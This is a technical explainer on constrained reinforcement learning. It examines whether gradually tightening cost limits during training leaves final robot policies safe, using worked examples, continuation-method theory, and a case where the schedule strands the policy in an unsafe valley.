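# Whether gradually tightening safety constraints during training leaves final policies reliably safe

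## What it means to tighten a safety constraint during training

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions) to earn more reward. When some actions could injure people or break equipment, engineers add a second number, called a cost, and limit how much of it the agent may accumulate. One approach starts with a loose limit and tightens it during training until it equals the limit that will apply in use.

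Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a floor scattered with hazard zones and, once in use, may spend an average of at most 25 time steps per crossing inside them. Its engineers start training with a limit of 100 so that the robot can learn to get across at all, then lower the limit to 75, 50, and finally 25. The last stage of training therefore uses the right limit, but this does not guarantee that the final policy keeps to it.

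The robot is invented, but the set-up is close to standard. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated arenas in which robots push boxes, press buttons and drive to goals among hazards. Each step that includes an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster benchmark of the same type, uses the same limit of 25.

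### The constrained decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a task as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward and a cost for each step, and a cost limit *d*. The agent's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T} r_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T} c_k\Big] \le d .$$

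Here π is the policy, *k* counts the steps of an episode (one run from start to finish), *r* and *c* are the reward and cost at each step, and 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes. Some papers give later steps less weight, which changes the arithmetic but not the idea. *J*<sub>c</sub>(π) is the policy's expected total cost. The feasible set contains all policies with *J*<sub>c</sub>(π) ≤ *d*, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest expected total reward.

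The target limit is the value of *d* that applies in deployment. A schedule is a rule *d*(*t*) that sets the limit at each point *t* of training. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider schedules that never rise and that end at the target. In the simplest, a straight line, the limit after a fraction *p* of training is (1 − *p*) times the starting limit plus *p* times the target. Other schedules have no timetable. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025), the limit changes with the agent's current performance.

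Lowering the limit shrinks the feasible set, since every policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets a limit of 100, but not vice versa. The best policy under a limit of 100 will often use most of it, because driving through a hazard is quicker than going round. A cut to 75 then puts the current policy outside the new feasible set, and the training algorithm usually has to give up reward to bring it back in. That loss can grow as the limit gets tighter. When Tomilin and colleagues trained one algorithm under fixed limits of 15, 25 and 35, reward fell substantially more from 25 to 15 than it rose from 25 to 35.

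### Why people loosen the limit early

An agent trained under a strict limit from the start may never learn how to earn the reward. Shperberg and colleagues show this on a toy grid where the agent must cross a river to reach a goal. The limit is five river tiles, which is just enough to walk straight across. Two standard algorithms trained under that limit from the start learned to stay on the starting tile, which satisfies the limit but earns no reward. This is probably because an untrained agent enters many river tiles long before it first reaches the far bank, so it often exceeds the limit and rarely sees any reward. Agents trained with a gradually tightened limit learned to cross. On a second map, which had a dry route around the water, the same gradual schedules produced policies that broke the limit, while training under the strict limit from the start did not.

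Ray and colleagues describe the same difficulty with fixed penalties. If the penalty for hazards is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) likewise argues that full constraints make early exploration inefficient. In CRAX, agents trained directly on the hardest courses often struggled to find a good policy, and on one walking task they became so cautious that they left part of their cost allowance unused. That comparison varied the difficulty of the course and kept the limit fixed, so it supports starting with easier tasks more than it supports starting with a looser limit.

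Starting with a loose limit makes sense only if the extra violations during training are acceptable. Shperberg and colleagues give the example of rescue workers who will have three minutes in freezing water on a real call, and who first practice in warmer water, where the limit is 15 minutes. Robots typically get this safer practice in a simulator. When training happens around real people, a loose early limit may be unacceptable no matter how good the final policy is.

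### Two ways to enforce a limit

A schedule only sets the constraint's numerical limit. The training algorithm has to make the policy satisfy that limit, and most work on gradual tightening uses one of two methods to do this.

The first is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on cost relative to reward. The agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost, while the algorithm keeps adjusting λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

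where η sets the speed of adjustment. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation: the price rises while the policy is over the limit and can fall once the policy is under it. If the price reacts too slowly, the policy goes on violating; if it reacts too strongly, the policy becomes overcautious. The result can be a cost that swings back and forth across the limit, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a broadly recognized problem. A falling schedule adds a complication of its own. Each cut leaves the policy suddenly over the limit, and the price needs time to climb to the level that the new limit requires. If training stops during the climb, the final policy is still too costly.

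The other device is the trust region, a cap on how far a single update may change the policy. At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the best-known method of this type, searches within the cap for the change that most improves reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit. Because the policy changes only a little, data from the old policy can still be used to predict the new policy's cost fairly well. The cap is also a reason to tighten the limit in small steps, because after a cut straight from 100 to 25, there may be no policy within the cap that meets the new limit.

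In theory CPO stays close to the constraint, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that practical implementations rely on approximations. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, Ray and colleagues found that CPO's final policies exceeded the limit by an average of 59 percent as much as an unconstrained agent did. For two multiplier methods the figure was below 3 percent, but they earned only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained agent's reward. When the limit is tightened on a schedule, both violations and reward still depend on the algorithm used to enforce it.

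### Limits on the average, on each episode and on each step

The CMDP formula limits average cost, so a policy can satisfy it even if some episodes exceed the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven ways of writing a safety constraint, of which three matter most here. A limit on expected cost holds if total cost averages at most *d* over many episodes. A limit on each episode holds if the episode's total cost is at most *d* with probability 1. A limit on each step holds if no single step costs more than some threshold.

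Suppose the finished robot touches no hazards on nine crossings in ten, but gets stuck in one for 250 steps on the tenth. Its average cost is 25, so it meets the expected-cost limit, but every tenth crossing exceeds a per-episode limit of 25 by a factor of ten. Because cost is never negative, a robot that averages 25 cannot reach 250 on more than one crossing in ten. If the robot instead spends 20 steps in hazards on every crossing, it meets both the expected-cost limit and the per-episode limit, but breaks a per-step rule of no contact 20 times per crossing.

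The average cost doesn't show which of the two robots is more dangerous, because that depends on what a unit of cost stands for. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, raises a similar objection about driving, where a policy can keep its expected cost within budget and still make the one unsafe maneuver that causes a crash.

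A limit on expected cost can control the probability of any violation only if the limit is very small. If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.01, then the probability that an episode contains an unsafe step is also at most 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost function based on this fact. The two kinds of limit are not equivalent, because a limit on the probability does not imply the same limit on the expected number. With a limit of 25 expected unsafe steps, this reasoning gives no useful bound on the probability, which can never exceed 1.

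Most experiments nevertheless use expected cost. It has the same mathematical form as expected reward, which makes it convenient for multiplier methods, and stricter formulations usually lower the reward an agent can earn. When a paper reports that a policy "satisfies the constraint", the claim is therefore nearly always about an estimated average. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, average over 128 test episodes.

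### What "reliably safe" means

A tightening schedule leaves its final policies reliably safe when four conditions hold together.

1. The schedule reaches the target limit. An adaptive schedule that waits for the learner to succeed at each stage can stall at 40 and never arrive at 25.
2. The last iterate, meaning the policy that training ends with, meets the target. An average over the policies seen during training is no substitute. If cost swings between 10 and 40, its average may be 25, but a run that happens to stop at the top of a swing delivers a policy that costs 40.
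3. Nearly every seed gives the same outcome. A seed is the random starting point of a training run, and averages across seeds can hide failures: nine runs that end at a cost of 20 and one that ends at 70 also average 25.
4. The result holds in the conditions of use. Tomashevskiy notes that a driving policy may become unsafe when traffic grows denser, even if it performed well during training.

Each condition refers to the kind of limit the deployment imposes. If the robot's users need every crossing to stay under 25, a policy that averages 25 fails the second condition, no matter how steady its training was.

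The third condition is hard to check with only a few training runs. Tomilin and colleagues ran every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the results looked more settled than they did after all 20. Many comparisons in this field use three to five seeds, which is too few to show that failures are rare.

Safety during training is a different property from safety after convergence. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the requirement that every policy the agent executes while learning has an expected cost of at most *d*. A schedule that starts above this target allows early policies to exceed it by design, so a robot that incurs 80 units of cost in an early episode is within the schedule's limit but over the target. Wachi and colleagues draw the same distinction between algorithms that aim for safety after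 convergence and those that also try to guarantee it during training.

A method can violate a safety constraint during training and still produce a final policy that satisfies it. In one CRAX task, a humanoid robot has to move forward under a speed limit. Of the four methods whose violations Tomilin and colleagues tracked through training, three exceeded the cost limit on this task, one of them by more than the limit itself on average, but all four ended within it. A run with few violations overall may also finish with an unsafe policy. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) points out that if researchers simply add up violations across episodes, an episode well under the limit can cancel one that went over.

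Task performance is a third quantity. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost per step over the whole of training. A higher reward or a lower average cost during training is not evidence about the final policy's cost. Papers on gradual schedules often emphasize higher reward, which is the main reason to use a schedule but doesn't show whether the final policy is safe.

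### Continuation methods

The theory behind gradual tightening comes from continuation methods in numerical mathematics, also called homotopy methods. These methods solve an easy problem first, then change it into the hard one in small steps, using each solution as the starting guess for the next. For the robot, the solutions form a curve, called the solution path, as the cost limit moves from 100 to 25. If the path is unbroken and each cut is small enough to leave the learner close to the next solution, following the path leads to a solution at the target limit. Small steps do not guarantee that such a path exists. The path may turn back on itself at a fold, leaving no nearby solution once the limit tightens further, or it may split at a bifurcation, and the learner may follow a branch that ends at a bad solution. A reinforcement learner also works from noisy estimates of reward and cost,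 so it can drift away even from a smooth path.

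## Proofs that a gradual schedule can reach the target

A proof that gradual tightening works has to show that the solution path continues unbroken to the target limit and that the learner stays close enough to follow it. For a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, linear programming is enough to prove the first part. A proof of both parts exists for a related problem in control engineering, where the schedule changes a discount factor instead of a cost limit.

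### Predicting and correcting

In *Introduction*, the first chapter of their textbook on continuation, Allgower and Georg (1990) trace the method back at least to Poincaré's work in the 1880s. The usual procedure alternates between a predictor, which moves the problem a little way toward the target and guesses the new solution, and a corrector, which improves the guess until it solves the new problem. Mai, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Predictor-Corrector* that the correction keeps errors from building up along the way.

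In the standard version that Chu describes, the guess is a step along the tangent to the solution curve, and the corrector is a series of Newton iterations, each of which solves a linear approximation of the equations. *Lectures on Numerical Methods In Bifurcation Problems* describes the simplest guess, a "trivial predictor" that reuses the old solution. Reinforcement learning with a falling cost limit normally works this way. When the wheeled robot's limit drops from 100 to 75, its network keeps its weights, and further training acts as the corrector. The error of this guess grows in proportion to the cut in the limit. The error of a tangent step grows with the square of the cut, so halving the cut reduces that error to about a quarter.

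To see when a path exists, write down the conditions that the best policy satisfies when the limit binds:

$$F(\theta,\lambda;d)=\begin{pmatrix}\nabla J_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\nabla J_c(\theta)\\[2pt] J_c(\theta)-d\end{pmatrix}=0 .$$

θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, *J*<sub>r</sub> for its expected total reward, and λ for the Lagrange multiplier. The first line means no small change in θ improves reward minus λ times cost. The second means the policy's cost equals the allowed limit. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of *F* with respect to θ and λ.

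The implicit function theorem applies if θ and λ solve the equations at some limit, the Jacobian there is invertible, and both *F* and the Jacobian are continuous. Every limit close enough to that one then has exactly one solution near (θ, λ), and that solution changes continuously with the limit.

How close is close enough depends on the size of the inverse Jacobian, *M*, and on how fast the Jacobian changes as the parameters move, *K*. The *Lectures* derive a general bound on the step. For a cost limit it becomes very simple, because *d* enters the equations only by subtraction:

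$$\Delta d_{\max}=\frac{1}{4M^{2}K}-\delta .$$

The last term, δ, is the size of *F* at the starting point, so it measures how far the learner is from solving the current stage. If a policy exceeds its current limit by 3 units, the next guaranteed cut is at least 3 units smaller. The formula gives a step that is certain to work, but larger steps may work too.

As the Jacobian gets close to singular, *M* grows and the guaranteed step shrinks. For the equation *x*² = *d*, with *d* falling from 1, the guaranteed step is *d*/2, so the schedule runs 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. It never reaches zero, where the roots √*d* and −√*d* meet in a fold. *Newton's Method as Corrector* (Allgower and Georg, 1990) uses a weaker assumption that permits folds, but following the curve around a fold requires letting *d* rise again, which a schedule that only tightens can't do.

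In practice nobody knows *M* or *K* in advance. Mai and colleagues note that step sizes and stopping rules usually come from hand-made heuristics, and that bad choices can make the solver lose the path. They trained a small network to choose both. On a standard task of aligning 3D scans of a toy rabbit, it needed 169 correction steps, compared with 783 for the classic fixed schedule, with nearly the same error. The result favors schedules that respond to the solver's progress, although the problems tested contain no safety limits.

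### A finite CMDP is a linear program

For finite CMDPs there is a way to avoid the Jacobian altogether. An occupancy measure ρ(*s*, *a*) records how often a policy visits state *s* and takes action *a* there, with a discount factor γ that makes later visits count for less. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write the problem in terms of ρ. With rewards to maximize, it reads

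$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\rho\ge 0}\;&\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\;&\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,\\ &\sum_a\rho(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')=(1-\gamma)\,\sigma(s)\quad\text{for every } s.\end{aligned}$$

*P* gives the transition probabilities and σ the probability of starting in each state. The last line requires visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the transitions into it. The factor 1 − γ makes ρ sum to 1, and the limit *d* uses the same scale. Dividing ρ(*s*, *a*) by the sum of ρ over all actions in *s* gives the policy's probability of choosing *a* there.

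Every line is linear in ρ, and *d* appears only as a constant on one right-hand side. Tightening the limit therefore moves one face of the feasible region inward and leaves the others in place.

The best return is a concave function of the limit *d*. Averaging the best occupancy measures at two limits gives one that meets the limit halfway between them and earns the mean of their returns, so the best return at the halfway limit is at least that mean. The function is also piecewise linear. On a plot of return against cost, the finitely many deterministic policies (those that never randomize) are points, and their mixtures fill the polygon those points span. As *d* increases, the best return follows the upper edge of the polygon until it reaches its maximum, then stays flat.

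The set of optimal occupancy measures also changes continuously. By a standard result of linear programming, if only the right-hand side of the constraints changes and the problem stays feasible, every old optimum has a new optimum within a distance proportional to the change.

Suppose the robot has two routes. The short one gives a reward of 10 and costs 5, and the long one gives a reward of 6 and costs 0. If the robot takes the short route with probability *q*, its expected reward is 6 + 4*q* and its expected cost is 5*q*. For any cost limit *d* from 0 to 5, the best choice is *q* = *d*/5, which gives an expected reward of 6 + 0.8*d*.

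| Limit *d* | Share of runs on the short route | Best return, limit on the average | Best return, limit on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 60% | 8.4 | 6 |
| 1 | 20% | 6.8 | 6 |
| 0 | 0% | 6 | 6 |

At a limit of 1, the optimal feasible policy takes the short route in one run out of five, and each of those runs has a cost of 5, five times the limit. In this example, the best policy changes smoothly as the limit tightens because the limit applies to the average cost. If it applied to every run, the short route would be forbidden as soon as the limit fell below 5, and the best policy would switch all at once.

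The example also satisfies the implicit function condition. For *d* between 0 and 5, the optimality conditions are 4 − 5λ = 0 and 5*q* − *d* = 0, and the Jacobian has determinant 25. These equations are linear, so *K* is zero. The formula therefore doesn't limit the step size, and a single cut in *d* from 5 to 1 works as well as a hundred small ones.

More generally, anyone who knows the transition probabilities of a small CMDP can solve the linear program at the target limit and skip the schedule. The linear program shows that nothing in the problem prevents a gradual approach. The argument for using one is that learning is difficult, as in the river example of Shperberg and colleagues, where agents under the strict limit stayed on the starting tile.

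Larger problems with one cost limit behave much like the two routes. Some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, and Zadorojniy and Shwartz use this fact to prove that changing the probability in that state yields an optimal policy for every limit in a range. Outside that range the policy has to start using different actions, which corresponds to a corner of the polygon.

Moving from a simulator to a real robot is a different kind of change, because it alters the transition probabilities and therefore the left-hand side of the program. *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) treats such changes separately.

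### Room to spare at the target

The linear program has a solution if some policy can meet the target limit. Training algorithms usually require a stronger condition, that some policy is strictly feasible, meaning its expected cost is below the target by some margin. Optimization theorists call this Slater's condition.

The reason is the multiplier. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), a merely feasible policy suffices for strong duality, which means that some price on cost gives the same optimal value as the limit itself. Slater's condition adds a bound on how high that price has to be. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses a bound of this kind to cap the multiplier during training. For a single limit it takes the form

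$$\lambda^{*}\le\frac{R_{\max}-J_r(\tilde\pi)}{d-J_c(\tilde\pi)},$$

where π̃ is any strictly feasible policy and *R*<sub>max</sub> is any number that the best return can't exceed.

In the two-route example, the long route can serve as π̃ and 10 as *R*<sub>max</sub>. The bound is then 4/*d*, which equals 4 at a limit of 1 and 40 at a limit of 0.1. The true Lagrange multiplier stays at 0.8, but an algorithm that relies only on the bound must allow for much larger values as the target gets closer to the lowest achievable cost.

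Cost can't go below zero, so no policy is strictly feasible when the target is exactly zero. Every multiplier from 0.8 upward is then optimal, and a multiplier that rises with each violation can never come down again. A target of zero violations is therefore an awkward endpoint for this sort of schedule, even when a perfectly safe policy exists. Stopping at a small positive limit avoids the problem but permits a small cost.

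The multiplier also bounds the reward lost when the limit is cut from *d* to *d*′. The best return falls by at most λ′(*d* − *d*′), where λ′ is an optimal multiplier at the tighter limit. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) and *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2021) use this duality to analyze changes in cost budgets, assuming strict feasibility. In the example with two routes, cutting the limit from 5 to 1 lowers the best return from 10 to 6.8, a loss of 3.2, which equals the bound of 0.8 × 4.

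### From visit frequencies to network weights

The linear program is written in terms of occupancy measures, which describe how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. A reinforcement learner adjusts network weights instead, and a straight path in occupancy measures can correspond to a very different path in the weights. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this hidden convexity, meaning that the problem is generally nonconvex in the policy but convex in the occupancy measure.

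Optimal policies can jump when a tighter limit requires visits to states that the policy never visited before. At a limit of 5, the robot always takes the short route, so the optimal occupancy measure does not determine how it behaves on the long route. At a limit of 4.9, it should take the long route on 2 percent of runs. The occupancy measure barely changes, but the robot now has to act well somewhere it may have no experience. Zadorojniy and Shwartz warn that optimal policies are not continuous in general.

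The path can also be longer in the weights than in occupancy measures. Suppose a single weight *w* determines the probability of taking the short route by the usual softmax formula, *q* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*w*</sup>). The size of the inverse Jacobian is then 1/(5*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 1.25 at a limit of 1 and about 20 at a limit of 0.05. Reaching zero cost would require *w* to go to minus infinity, so the path has no endpoint in the weights even though it has one in occupancy measures.

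A network that always picks the same route can't follow the path, because it has only *q* = 0 and *q* = 1 available and must switch routes entirely as soon as the limit drops below 5. In other networks, different weights can produce the same policy. With the common ReLU activation, for example, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged. Solutions then come in continuous families, so the Jacobian is singular everywhere along them and the implicit function theorem doesn't apply in its simple form.

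*Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain gradient-based algorithms can get within any chosen error of the global optimum and of the constraint limit. The proof assumes that some transformation makes the problem convex and, in the basic version, that this transformation is invertible. The transformation doesn't have to be known, because the algorithms work directly on the original variables. They solve the problem at a fixed limit, so they could serve as the corrector at each stage of a gradual schedule, but the result gives no reason to use stages.

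*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) assumes that the learner can shift its occupancy measure slightly toward the optimal one from any setting of the parameters. A network that can only choose one route or the other violates this assumption, and a network too small to treat different states differently may violate it too.

### Feasible sets in one piece

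A learner that isn't exactly on the optimal path may still be able to reach a safe policy, provided the feasible set isn't split into separate pieces. In *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) prove that superlevel sets, which contain all policies whose average reward is at least some threshold, are connected. This means that a continuous path within the set joins any two of its policies.

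Their theorem concerns reward, but it also covers a cost limit if the reward is the negative of the cost. The policies with cost at most *d* then form a superlevel set of that reward, so the feasible set is connected at every limit.

The proof constructs the path explicitly. Given policies π₁ and π₂, let μ₁(*s*) and μ₂(*s*) be the long-run share of time that each spends in state *s*. The policies along the path are

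$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)=\frac{\alpha\,\mu_1(s)\,\pi_1(a\mid s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_2(s)\,\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\alpha\,\mu_1(s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_2(s)},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

The visit frequencies of π<sub>α</sub> are a weighted average of those of π₁ and π₂, so its cost changes linearly from that of π₁ to that of π₂. If the learner has a policy that meets only the loose limit, and some other policy meets the target, then cost falls steadily along the path of mixed policies from the first to the second.

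The theorem assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. A robot that can get permanently stuck in a pit violates this assumption, and many safety limits are meant to prevent such irreversible accidents. Zeng and colleagues note that the result extends to discounted rewards.

The result also extends from tables of probabilities to a class of neural networks. The first layer must be at least twice as wide as the number of states, each later layer must be narrower than the one before, and the activation must be of a suitable type, such as leaky ReLU. A problem with a million states would need a first layer of at least two million neurons. According to the paper, such networks are impractical when there are many states.

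Zeng and colleagues prove that one path works for every reward function at once, because the formula for the path doesn't contain the reward. They call this property equiconnectedness and use it to study attacks on the reward signal. Although they don't say so, it also means that if both end policies meet several cost limits, so does every policy on the path between them. Under the theorem's assumptions, adding more limits on expected cost therefore doesn't split the feasible set. Showing that each limit's feasible set is connected wouldn't be enough to prove this, because two connected sets can overlap in separate patches.

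A path may exist without the learner finding it. To build one from the formula, the learner would already need the safe policy at its end. Gradient-based training uses only the local slope, and connectedness doesn't guarantee that following the slope leads to the target. The paper's example is a volcano-shaped function. Its superlevel sets are all discs or rings, hence connected, but the slope at the bottom of the crater is zero, so a search that starts there stays there. Connectedness rules out an isolated false peak, since the peak would form a separate piece of its own superlevel set, but it still allows plateaus, where training can stall for a very long time.

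Even this limited result may not hold when sensors show only part of the state. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work on linear control in which the corresponding sets are connected when the controller sees the full state and disconnected when it doesn't. They leave open whether the same is true in Markov decision processes.

### Discount annealing

Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that a gradual schedule works from start to finish, learning algorithm included. Their task is to keep an unstable system under control, for example a pole balanced on a moving cart. In the linear case the state evolves as *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *Ax*<sub>*t*</sub> + *Bu*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the controller chooses *u*<sub>*t*</sub> = *Kx*<sub>*t*</sub>, where *K* is now the matrix to learn. A controller is stabilizing if disturbances die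 out over time. The learner minimizes

$$J(K\mid\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big(x_t^{\top}Qx_t+u_t^{\top}Ru_t\big)\Big],$$

which penalizes large states and large control inputs through the matrices *Q* and *R*.

The real task has γ = 1. If the system is unstable and the learner starts with *K* = 0, the total cost is infinite and the learner has no gradient to follow. Discounting avoids this problem because the discounted cost equals the undiscounted cost of a damped system, in which √γ multiplies both *A* and *B*. With enough damping, even the zero controller has a finite cost.

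Perdomo and colleagues prove that solving only a single heavily discounted problem can produce a controller that leaves the real system unstable. They take a system in which one of two state variables doubles at every step. For any choice of *Q* and *R*, and any discount heavy enough to make the uncontrolled system stable, some matrix *B* exists for which the best discounted controller fails to stabilize the real system, even though a stabilizing controller exists.

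Their algorithm, discount annealing, raises γ in rounds:

1. Start with *K* = 0 and a γ small enough for the cost to be finite.
2. Improve *K* by policy gradient, which follows the slope of the cost, until its cost is within a fixed margin of the best possible at the current γ.
3. Keep *K* and search for a larger γ, at most 1, at which its cost is between 2.5 and 8 times its present cost.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new γ. Once γ reaches 1, run policy gradient a final time and return the result.

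The proof relies on a known property of this control problem: a controller that is nearly optimal at one discount factor still stabilizes the damped system at a slightly larger one. Each round therefore starts with a finite cost and a usable slope. Let *C*\* be the lowest cost that any controller can achieve at γ = 1. The permitted rate of change is then at least

$$\gamma_{t+1}\ge\Big(1+\frac{1}{128\,(C^{*})^{4}}\Big)^{2}\gamma_t ,$$

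and the algorithm finishes within about 64(*C*\*)⁴ ln(1/γ₀) rounds, where γ₀ is the starting value. The final controller shrinks disturbances exponentially:

$$\lVert x_t\rVert\le\sqrt{2C^{*}}\;e^{-t/(4C^{*})}\,\lVert x_0\rVert .$$

The theorem still holds when the estimated costs and slopes have small errors. The required precision and the number of estimates are both polynomial in the size and difficulty of the problem.

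These rates are extremely cautious. With *C*\* = 10, the guaranteed growth in γ is less than two parts per million per round, but in 20 simulated trials of the cart and pole, the algorithm never needed more than nine rounds. It doesn't need the safe rate in advance, because step 3 finds a step size by testing the current controller.

For smooth nonlinear systems, the theorem guarantees stability only if the system starts within a small region around its balance point, and that region shrinks as *C*\* grows. Training also requires a simulator that can damp the dynamics artificially, which may be impossible on physical equipment. Cost no longer always rises with γ, so a random search replaces the binary search in step 3.

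The simulated cart and pole did better than this theorem guarantees. When training used starting states at a distance of 0.7 from balance, the final controllers in all five trials recovered from distances up to at least 0.769. The best controller for the linear approximation recovered from distances up to 0.703. At a training distance of about 0.75, however, the state of the damped system sometimes diverged to infinity. This left the gradient of the cost undefined, and the algorithm couldn't find a stabilizing controller.

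The adaptive step is the easiest part to transfer to a cost limit. Engineers could measure the current policy's cost and set the next limit modestly below it, instead of lowering the limit on a timetable. The warning about easy problems also applies, because a policy that is optimal under a loose limit may exceed the target limit.

The safety margin doesn't transfer, because a policy that uses its full allowance breaks the next limit even if the limit drops only slightly. Engineers can create a margin by training each stage to finish below its limit, though this lowers reward somewhat. Breaking a limit is also less damaging than instability in Perdomo and colleagues' problem, because a robot over its limit still produces finite costs and training can continue.

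The proof also relies on an earlier result that, for linear systems, policy gradient reaches the best controller from any stabilizing start, even though the problem is nonconvex. There is no such general result for neural networks trained under a cost limit, so a schedule that is slow enough in principle can still leave the learner off the path to the target.

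## How a gradual schedule can lose the safe solution

The path to the target limit can break in a few ways, and a problem with one adjustable parameter is enough to show the most dangerous ones.

### One parameter and two valleys

Let a policy have one parameter *x*, let its reward be *x* itself, and let its cost be

$$c(x)=(x^2-1)^2+0.3x+0.5 .$$

Plotted against *x*, the cost has two valleys with a ridge between them. Its slope, 4*x*³ − 4*x* + 0.3, is zero at three points: the bottom of the left valley (*x* = −1.036, cost 0.195), the top of the ridge (*x* = 0.075, cost 1.511), and the bottom of the right valley (*x* = 0.960, cost 0.794).

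Under a limit of 2, the feasible set is a single interval, and the best policy is at its right-hand end. When the limit falls below 1.511, the ridge becomes infeasible and the set splits in two. The split causes no abrupt change in training, because the learner is already well down the right-hand side of the ridge and the best policy on that side keeps changing smoothly. Below 0.794, the right-hand piece disappears.

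| Limit *d* | Best *x* in the right-hand piece | Multiplier there | Best *x* in the left-hand piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.16 | (only one piece) |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.48 | −0.45 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 3.33 | −0.56 |
| 0.795 | 0.98 | 8.96 | −0.56 |
| 0.3 | none | none | −0.87 |

Suppose the target is 0.3. Any *x* between about −1.18 and −0.87 meets it, but a schedule that began at 2 leaves the learner near *x* = 0.96 with a cost of 0.79. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because cost falls as *x* rises between the ridge and the bottom of the right valley. The penalty therefore pushes the policy back toward the point where it is stuck.

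A learner trained at the target limit from the start, beginning at *x* = 0, follows the gradient of reward minus *w* times the amount by which the cost exceeds 0.3. At *x* = 0 that gradient is 1 − 0.3*w*, so the policy moves left if *w* is above 10/3. The cost is steeper further left, so the policy keeps moving until *x* = −0.87, where the cost has fallen to 0.3. This policy is safe, though its reward is lower than the stuck learner's. With a smaller *w*, the policy moves right and ends up unsafe.

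The gradual run goes wrong at the start, when the limit is 2. That limit already permits *x* = 0, which has a cost of 1.5, so only reward matters, and optimizing it moves the policy over the ridge. A schedule that starts at 0.7 avoids this because the right-hand piece doesn't exist at any limit it passes through. Strict training can also fail. A learner that starts at *x* = 0.2 ends up in the right-hand valley under both strict and gradual training, and in the river example of Shperberg and colleagues, the strict limit made learning fail.

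A policy that could randomize would not get stuck. Choosing *x* = 1 one time in six and *x* = −1 otherwise gives an average cost of exactly 0.3 and an average reward of −0.67, which is better than −0.87, although one run in six has a cost of 0.8. The connected feasible sets of Zeng and colleagues depend on this kind of mixing, which gradient training on *x* alone can't produce.

### The multiplier as a warning sign

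On the right-hand branch the multiplier satisfies 1 = λ*c*′(*x*). The slope of the cost goes to zero at the bottom of the valley, so λ has to grow without bound. Close to the bottom, the slope is about 7.06 times the remaining distance in *x*, and the cost exceeds its minimum by about 3.53 times that distance squared. Eliminating the distance gives

$$\lambda\approx\frac{0.27}{\sqrt{d-0.794}} ,$$

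so the multiplier doubles each time the gap between the limit and the fold shrinks to a quarter.

The formula implies that 1/λ² falls to zero along a nearly straight line as the limit approaches the fold, so an engineer can estimate where the fold is by extending the line to zero. The multipliers at limits of 1 and 0.9 (0.475 and 0.697) give an estimate of about 0.81, which is slightly early and leaves time to stop. The multipliers have to be measured at stages where training has settled, because one that is still climbing after a cut gives little information about the path.

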